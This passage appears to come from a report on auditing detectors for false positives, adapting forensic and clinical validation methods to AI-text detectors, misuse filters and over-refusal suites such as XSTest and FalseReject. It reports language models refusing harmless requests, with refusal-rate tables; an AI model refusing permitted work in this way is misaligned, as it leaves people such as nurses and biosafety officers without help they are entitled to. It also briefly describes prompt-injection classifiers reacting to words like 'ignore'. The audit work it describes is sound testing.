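Legal requirements mostly concern procedure. The Newby decision holds a private university to its own rules, including any promise of an adviser, a hearing or an appeal. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) says that private schools in California must tell an accused student the charges and give the student a chance to respond. The law firm recommends that someone uninvolved in the original decision hear any appeal. A university could do all this and still give a detector's score too much weight.

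AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that some US universities are moving away from the software. Steptoe, another law firm, describes professors who have moved writing into the classroom or begun to hold oral exams. Supervised writing makes a detector largely unnecessary. Where students still write at home, dropping the detector may leave teachers to rely on their own suspicions, whose false-positive rate nobody has measured. Miller and colleagues likewise say that errors might rise if officers' subjective judgement replaces drug tests.

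Publishers can reject a manuscript without proving anything about it. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told Johnston that he doesn't screen submissions with detectors, but that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. In his view, a suspicious submission should lead to "rejection, not an accusation". This protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who isn't told the reason for a rejection can't contest it.

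### Fallback, refusal and accusation

The threshold $C_f/(C_f + C_m)$, used earlier to justify a wide safety margin, applies to any response to a flag. The harm from a false positive, $C_f$, depends on the response, so the same flag can justify one action and not another.

In the misuse example, the detector flags about 105 harmless requests for every real attempt. A fallback gives those 105 people a weaker answer, as Claude Fable 5 does with some biology questions. That is worth doing if missing one attempt is more than 105 times as bad as giving one person a weaker answer, which is plausible for biological weapons but not for rude jokes. An outright refusal harms each person more, especially a nurse who needs the answer quickly. Closing accounts or reporting their owners to the police because of a flag alone would be indefensible, since about 99% of the people flagged would have done nothing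 wrong.

An accusation needs much stronger evidence. If wrongly accusing a student is ten times as bad as missing a case of cheating, the probability that the student cheated must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The essay detector's flag gives a probability of 84%, which is too low for an accusation but easily justifies asking to see the student's drafts. The request should be neutral, since about one in six students asked will have written the essay themselves.

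Milder, reversible actions also allow time for confirmation. Under Colorado's summons, a person can wait at home for a laboratory result and has less reason to plead guilty than someone waiting in jail. A teacher can delay a grade instead of recording a zero. Publicity is much harder to reverse. In October 2026, as Visokay and colleagues recount, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, but readers around the world had heard about the suspicion before anyone had reached a conclusion.

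Even a private flag can harm a writer. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told Johnston that a prospective client had rejected her writing sample after several detectors flagged it. The client confirmed the screening but said the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw, who says she wrote every word, now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to seem human.

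## How to audit a detector for false positives

To judge how likely a flag is to be wrong, a teacher or moderator needs the detector's false-positive rate on texts like the one it flagged. A vendor's overall figure doesn't provide that, so someone has to do a specificity audit, which means running the detector on harmless material chosen because it is likely to be flagged. Chemists have written standards for such tests, and most of the steps can be adapted to text.

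### What the laboratory standards require

In the United States, the standard for validating tests for blood, semen and saliva is ANSI/ASB Standard 077, first published in 2020. OSAC's *Standard for the Development and Internal Validation of Forensic Serological Methods* (2018), an earlier draft, divides the work into two stages. In developmental validation, scientists establish the conditions under which a new method works and where it fails. In internal validation, each laboratory checks that the method performs as expected in its own hands, using different samples. The first stage includes:

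- specificity studies, which test the method in the presence of cross-reactive substances
- interference studies, which look for substances that suppress or change the signal
- mixture studies, on samples that combine body fluids
- stability studies, on stains of different ages, on different surfaces and stored in different ways
- population studies, on samples from many people
- robustness studies, which make small, deliberate changes to the procedure

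Laboratories must run controls and test the method on mock casework, meaning samples of known origin that imitate real evidence. A laboratory that omits a required study must document why. If a laboratory changes the procedure, it must check whether the change affects results and, if so, validate the method again.

Myers and Adkins followed much of this pattern when they compared three saliva tests in Miami. They tested diluted human saliva, other human fluids, and saliva from six kinds of animal. Saliva from dogs, cats, ferrets and a pot-bellied pig tested negative, but saliva from guinea pigs and rats tested positive on all three. They also mixed saliva with blood and with semen, and swabbed water bottles, soda cans and skin to imitate real evidence.

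Many laboratories do less. In a master's thesis, Wornes (2017) found that earlier attempts to validate Phadebas paper lacked scientific rigour, and listed temperature, mixed stains and the surface under the stain among the factors that still needed testing. In its *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 077* (2023), the American Academy of Forensic Sciences says laboratories are "encouraged" to meet the standard. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists one laboratory with only partial implementation since June 2024 and seven provisions not in place.

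A laboratory can adapt these studies to a technology they weren't designed for. When a New York City laboratory validated a test that identifies body fluids by their proteins, the guidelines it followed included a criterion about contaminants that block DNA tests. The laboratory knew of no contaminant that blocks protein detection, so it used that part of the validation to test vaginal fluid and animal blood, saliva and semen.

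### Testing with and without the suspect substance

Hospital laboratories have a more detailed method for testing one suspected interferent at a time. An interferent is a substance that changes a result without being what the test measures. The main guideline is EP07, *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (McEnroe, Dimeski and colleagues, 2018). Its publisher, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), reaffirmed it in 2022, and it has come with a step-by-step guide since March 2026.

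McEnroe and colleagues warn that laboratories cannot easily detect errors caused by interferents, even with routine equipment checks, and so want manufacturers to look for these errors when designing a test. Developers of text detectors should do the same, because a teacher who sees only a score cannot tell that a student's plain English produced it.

CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry* describes the basic experiment, called paired-difference testing. The analyst divides a sample, adds the suspect substance to one part, measures both parts and takes the difference. *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers*, a study of a blood test for signs of brain injury, used this method to test 15 common substances, including antibiotics and painkillers. The researchers dissolved each substance in a solvent and added the solution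 to blood samples at three times the concentration expected in patients. They added the same volume of pure solvent to the control samples so that they would not mistake an effect of the solvent for an effect of the substance. They tested each sample eight times and had decided beforehand that a difference of 30% would count as interference.

The number of repeats depends on how much a test's results vary. *Cross-interference of hemolysis, icterus and lipemia*, a study of common problems with blood samples, cites EP07's advice to use at least five when the largest acceptable error is more than twice the normal variation between repeats. If a substance interferes, the analyst then varies its concentration to find the level at which interference begins. *Application of the latest CLSI EP guidelines in light-initiated chemiluminescent assay* follows this order for a testosterone test, using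 a simple screen for every substance and a dose-response experiment only for those that interfere in the screen.

Most text detectors return the same score whenever they process the same text, so running it eight times adds nothing. The equivalent of a repeat is another text of the same kind by a different writer. (If a language model acts as the detector, its verdict may vary, and repeats are useful too.)

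### Choosing the texts

The auditor starts by writing down the marker the detector responds to, before seeing any results. For a perplexity detector, the marker is predictable wording, and for an embedding detector, it is similarity to stored harmful requests. For a trained classifier, the auditor has to guess, for example from what the developer has published about the training data. With the guess written down, the auditor can later check whether the results confirmed it.

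The auditor then lists harmless material that carries the marker or mimics it. If the marker is predictable wording, the list might include learners' essays, contracts, the methods sections of scientific papers and passages that thousands of websites have copied. If the marker is a set of keywords, the list would include figures of speech, quotations and reports of threats. Mimics are harder to think of, but they could include a heading that the software parses as part of a sentence, or a Latin letter typed by accident in a Cyrillic word, which Ozaman found in genuine Kazakh writing.

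The panel also needs two controls. A random sample of ordinary harmless texts gives a false positive rate for comparison and may reveal errors that nobody predicted. A set of genuine targets, such as essays known to be written by AI, shows whether the detector works at all, since one that never flags anything would otherwise pass the audit.

Every item used as a harmless example must be known to be harmless. For AI-text detectors, the simplest safeguard is to use text saved before ChatGPT's release. Ozaman took passages from a copy of the Kazakh Wikipedia saved on 1 May 2022, and from web pages that an archive had captured before the release. Epoch AI checked each passage against an archived copy of its original source. A date on a web page is weaker evidence than a dated copy, because the owner can change the text without changing the date.

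Dates can't show which requests are harmless when auditing a misuse detector, because a request from 2019 can be as harmful as one from 2026. The auditor can ask nurses, security engineers and toxicologists to contribute questions they have asked at work, and have at least two experts review each one. The reviewers should record separately whether the request is harmless and whether the developer's rules allow it, because a single label would hide harmless questions that the rules forbid.

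Researchers who compare human and AI text often remove titles and formatting first, so that a detector can't tell the two apart by layout. Epoch AI trimmed titles and headings for this reason. An audit for a university should also include the essays as students submit them, since the formatting itself may cause a false flag.

### Changing one thing at a time

A panel can show that a detector flags security engineers' questions, but not why. To find out, the auditor can repeat Li and colleagues' insertion test, adding a suspect word to one copy of a harmless text and a neutral word to another. The neutral word is the control, like the pure solvent in the blood experiment. Any inserted word can make a sentence clumsy or slightly change its subject, so only the difference between the detector's results on the two copies is evidence that the suspect word triggers it. For texts that already contain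 the suspect word, the auditor can use Li and colleagues' removal test.

Auditors can learn more by recording scores as well as verdicts. If the word "override" raises a request's score from 0.30 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.50, the verdict doesn't change, but the word might push a slightly different request over the threshold. Auditors can also detect a consistent shift in scores with far fewer texts than they would need to detect a change in verdicts.

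Style needs a different kind of pair, such as the edited and unedited manuscripts that Park and colleagues compared. To measure how much an editor had changed, they used the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{characters deleted} + \text{characters added}}{\text{characters in the original}}$$

If an editor deletes 120 characters from a 1,000-character abstract and adds 150, $r$ is (120 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.27. In a dose-response experiment, the manuscripts were then divided into five groups, from lightly to heavily edited, to check whether the change in score grew from group to group. A steady rise or fall with $r$ is better evidence that the editing caused the change than a single average, which a few odd manuscripts could produce.

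The dose can also be the number of suspect words or the position of a request in the prompt. Li and colleagues put five harmless questions into one prompt and found that a Mistral model retrained with StruQ was less likely to answer a question the later it came.

The table below matches the forensic studies with tests for text, and with errors from earlier sections that each test could catch.

| Laboratory study | Equivalent for text | An error it could catch |
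|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Harmless texts that share the marker | Perplexity detectors flag learners' essays |
| Interference | Insert a suspect word, then a neutral one | ProtectAIv2 reacts to "ignore" |
| Mixture | Two harmless requests in one prompt | A retrained model refuses the second |
| Stability | Cut the text short or change its format | Kazakh detectors flag 50-word excerpts |
| Population | Many writers, with a rate for each group | Security staff get most of the refusals |
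| Robustness | Move the threshold slightly | Log-rank flags everything at 0.5 |

Before the first run, the auditor records the detector's version and threshold. Epoch AI did this because companies can update their products without notice. It found no false positives with Pangram 3.3.2, but that result may not hold for Pangram 4, which Visokay and colleagues tested later.

Auditors have to repeat the audit after every update, because training that makes a detector or model catch more harm can also create false positives. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. Two of the models resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20%. Repeating a software audit takes little work, since the panel already exists.

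### A worked example for biology questions

Suppose a developer stores several hundred harmful biology requests, and an embedding filter flags any new request whose similarity to one of them is at least 0.80. The filter, the panel and all the results in this example are invented.

The marker is similarity to a stored request in subject and wording. The auditor expects false positives among people who work with dangerous organisms to protect others from them. She collects 60 questions from each of five groups, at most one per person. Two biologists check that each question is harmless, and she reports how many they disagreed about. As controls, she adds 60 questions about recipes and train times and 60 harmful requests that are not in the store. The filter flags none of the recipe and train questions and 51 of the harmful requests.

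| Group | Flagged out of 60 | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | 0 | 0% | 0–5% |
| Food safety and pest control | 3 | 5% | 2–14% |
| History and news of outbreaks | 6 | 10% | 5–20% |
| Hospital laboratories | 9 | 15% | 8–26% |
| Biosafety officers | 21 | 35% | 24–48% |

The filter flagged 39 of the 300 biology questions, or 13%, but that rate applies only to this panel. If 90% of the developer's biology traffic came from schools and 2.5% from each of the other groups, the filter would flag about 1.6% of it. It would still flag about 35% of biosafety officers' questions.

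Next, the auditor takes 60 harmless everyday questions and makes two copies of each, adding "enzyme" to one and "pathogen" to the other. For example, "Which chapter should I read before the quiz?" becomes "Which chapter should I read before the enzyme quiz?" and "Which chapter should I read before the pathogen quiz?" The filter flags none of the originals, two of the "enzyme" copies and 14 of the "pathogen" copies, including those of the two questions it flagged with "enzyme". The two "enzyme" flags suggest that any biology term brings a question closer to the stored requests. The other 12 flags are due to the word "pathogen" in particular.

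Only the 12 questions where the verdicts differ help to compare the two words. If "pathogen" and "enzyme" had equal effects, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all 12 going the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^{12}$, or about 1 in 2,000, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

To test whether style matters, she writes each of 60 harmless questions in a chatty version ("what kills salmonella on a chopping board?") and a formal one ("Which disinfectants are effective against *Salmonella* on food-preparation surfaces?"). The filter flags three questions in both versions, eight only in the formal version and one only in the chatty version. If style had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. This suggests that formal wording causes flags, but she would want more pairs before telling the developer so.

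She then varies the number of suspect words. The filter flags 14 of the 60 everyday questions when they contain one suspect word, 24 with two and 33 with three. When she surrounds a single suspect word with a hundred words of ordinary text, the filter flags only three questions, because the embedding model averages over all the tokens and so gives each word less weight. People who ask short questions are therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged.

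The developer responds by raising the threshold to 0.86. On the same panel, the filter now flags eight of the biosafety officers' questions instead of 21, but it catches only 44 of the 60 harmful requests instead of 51. The count of eight probably understates the false positives, because the developer chose the threshold by looking at those same questions. When the auditor collects 60 new questions from other biosafety officers, the filter flags 12 of them, or 20%. OSAC's draft calls for different samples in the two stages of validation to avoid this bias.

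### How many texts an audit needs

A clean result on a small panel proves little. If the true false-positive rate is $p$ and the items are independent, the chance that a detector flags none of $n$ harmless items is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With any higher rate, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely.

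Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 passages, which gives an upper limit on the false positive rate of 3/495, or about 0.6%. But the passages came from 99 authors, five from each and sometimes more than one from the same work, and Epoch AI notes that they are not fully independent. If a detector always gives the same result for all five passages by an author, only the 99 authors count as separate tests, and the limit rises to 3/99, or about 3%.

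The truth probably lies between these extremes. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent items as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of passages per author and $\rho$ measures how alike a detector's verdicts are within one author's work, from 0 (no more alike than between authors) to 1 (identical). With $\rho = 0.5$, the 495 passages are worth 165 and the limit is 1.8%. A test without any errors can't reveal $\rho$, so an honest report gives both 0.6% and 3%. For scientific writing alone, with 33 authors, the cautious limit is about 9%.

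The same problem affects prompts. Sixty requests made by swapping nouns in one template are closer to one item than to 60.

The formula also gives the panel size needed to expose a problem. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of a group's texts, the chance of seeing no error in 59 of them is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. An auditor therefore needs 59 texts per group to be 95% sure of finding at least one error. That number falls to 14 if the error rate is 20% and rises to 299 if it is 1%.

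To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000, or 0.01%, a detector must classify about 30,000 independent items with no mistakes, or about 47,000 with one. Archives of old web pages can supply that many human texts. But nobody is likely to collect 30,000 essays by Kazakh schoolchildren or have experts vet 30,000 questions from toxicologists, so a 0.01% claim for general text can't be checked for most of the groups who have reason to worry about it.

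When an auditor reports many groups separately, some can appear to have a high false positive rate by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 59 items from each of 20 groups, and the actual false positive rate is 1% in all of them. Each group has about a 12% chance of two or more errors, so two or three groups will probably appear to have a rate above 3%. The remedy is to retest those groups on new items before drawing a conclusion.

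### Why the share of traffic flagged is a different figure

Companies often publish the share of all sessions or documents that their detector flags, because they can read it from their logs. The false-positive rate requires knowing which items were harmless, and the logs don't contain that. If $b$ is the share of real targets, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share flagged is

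$$q = s\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

A detector's log of flags isn't enough to calculate its false-positive rate without knowing what share of the texts AI wrote. Suppose a university's detector flags 12% of essays and catches 90% of those written by AI. If AI wrote none of the essays, every flag is wrong and the false-positive rate is 12%. If AI wrote 10%, correct flags account for 9 of the 12 percentage points. The other 3 points are false flags on the 90% of essays written by people, so the false-positive rate is 3.3%. If AI wrote 13.3%, every flag is correct and the false-positive rate is zero.

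When targets are very rare, as with attempts to build weapons, $q$ is close to the average false-positive rate across all harmless traffic. But $q$ is still a poor guide to the false-positive rate for any one group, just as Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions was a poor guide for biologists who used Fable 5. That figure also can't be compared with a rate per request, because a session can contain many requests.

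### HateCheck, XSTest and their successors

Researchers have built public panels for some detectors. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech detectors. It divides them into 29 functional tests, each aimed at one ability. Eleven of these use text that isn't hateful, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Developers can therefore see which abilities a detector lacks, whereas overall accuracy would show only that something is wrong.

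Röttger and colleagues later applied the idea to language models that refuse harmless requests. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), their XSTest was the first test suite for this. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that a safe prompt, such as a question about how to "kill a process", has an unsafe counterpart, so a model can't do well on both by refusing whenever it sees the word "kill" or by answering everything.

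*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that an audit using only ordinary questions can miss false positives. A model refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming problems on average with either of two defences against misuse, Self-Reminder and RPO. On XSTest, however, Self-Reminder raised the model's refusal rate by 8 percentage points and RPO raised it by 16.

XSTest remains a common check in 2026, but it has only 250 safe prompts, which limits what it can show. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% for the detector Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a later detector, LR-Guard, and presents this as an improvement. These rates correspond to 12 and 10 false positives. The 95% confidence interval for LR-Guard's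 rate runs from about 2% to 7%, so a difference of two prompts is no evidence that LR-Guard is better.

The overall rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of prompt. XSTest has about 25 safe prompts of each type, so if all 12 of Arbiter's errors were on one type, the error rate for that type would be about 48%. A type with no observed errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 11%.

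Later suites are larger or more detailed. PHTest has 3,260 harmless prompts and OR-Bench about 80,000, all generated with language models. Other researchers have adapted XSTest to Hindi and to Singaporean culture, because a phrase that is innocent in one country may sound alarming in another. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marks the words in each that might cause a refusal, so an auditor can run a removal test on every prompt. A companion suite, MS-XSB, places the requests in longer conversations.

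Which models refuse too much depends on the suite. *FalseReject* (2025) compares eight models, most of them from 2024, on several suites, including its own new one. The table shows refusal rates on harmless prompts for four of the models.

| Model | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 39.8% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 25.6% | 8.5% | 58.1% |
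| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Average of all eight | 12.1% | 14.0% | 6.2% | 40.6% |

Llama 3.3 refused slightly more XSTest prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but Sonnet refused over four times as many PHTest prompts as Llama. The average refusal rate on FalseReject was more than six times that on OR-Bench. These rates don't show how often a model refuses ordinary users, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause refusals.

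For a specificity audit, these suites provide the harmless look-alikes and, in XSTest and XSB, the contrasting harmful prompts. They usually lack the neutral-word control and the dose-response step. A suite written by researchers also can't represent the questions that one hospital's nurses send.

### What an audit can miss

An auditor can test only the listed sources of false positives, plus whatever else a random sample contains. CLSI acknowledges that no practical strategy can identify every interferent. It also warns that a laboratory can wrongly identify a substance as an interferent by testing a form that doesn't occur in nature. Stilted prompts that a language model wrote around trigger words may mislead an auditor in the same way.

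CLSI treats screening as a complement to studies of real patients' samples. Its EP07 guideline also covers how to investigate a strange result, and CLSI asks laboratories to report their findings to the manufacturer. For a text detector, the equivalent is reviewing a random sample of flags from actual use and following up complaints. A successful appeal can provide a new kind of text for the panel, but only if the person knew about the flag and someone recorded the outcome.

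Public panels become less useful once developers train on them. Lu and colleagues trained their models on XSTest's 250 harmless-looking prompts and then included XSTest among their five tests. They disclosed this, and the other four tests are unaffected, but a good score on XSTest can't show how those models treat new prompts. The same problem can affect panels of old human writing. A vendor that uses hard-negative mining may already have trained its detector on the public archives where an auditor would look for pre-2022 texts. A private panel avoids this for a while, but every run on a vendor's website gives the vendor a copy of the texts.

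Writing from before 2022 can't show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing today, because some people have picked up phrases from chatbots and new subjects have appeared. If the auditor uses recent essays instead, nobody can be sure that they were written without AI. The auditor can have people write new texts under supervision, without access to AI, but this is expensive, and an essay written in an hour under observation differs from one that a student revises for a week.

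Experts may disagree about whether an item is harmless. *CourtGuard* expects few such disputes on XSTest, mostly over prompts that are "safe but sensitive", such as questions about personal information that may or may not be public. Disputes are likely to be more common over professional requests about pathogens or software flaws. Dropping the disputed items makes the rate look more certain but removes the cases where users most need to know what the detector will do. It is better to report the rate twice, once counting the disputed items as harmless and once counting them as harmful.

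A threshold that works for one population may not work for another. Ozaman set thresholds so that detectors would flag 1% of 391 human passages. Each threshold depends on about four passages, the ones with the highest scores, so a different sample of 391 would have given a different threshold. Ozaman calculates that the true false positive rate could be from 0.4% to 2.6%. That range assumes that new texts come from the same population as the 391 passages, which included no student essays, so the rate for student essays could fall outside it.

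Before using a detector, a university can estimate the false positive rate by testing the detector on old work by its own students. If the detector flags none of 300 essays from before 2022, each by a different student, the university can be 95% confident that the false positive rate for such essays is no higher than about 1%.
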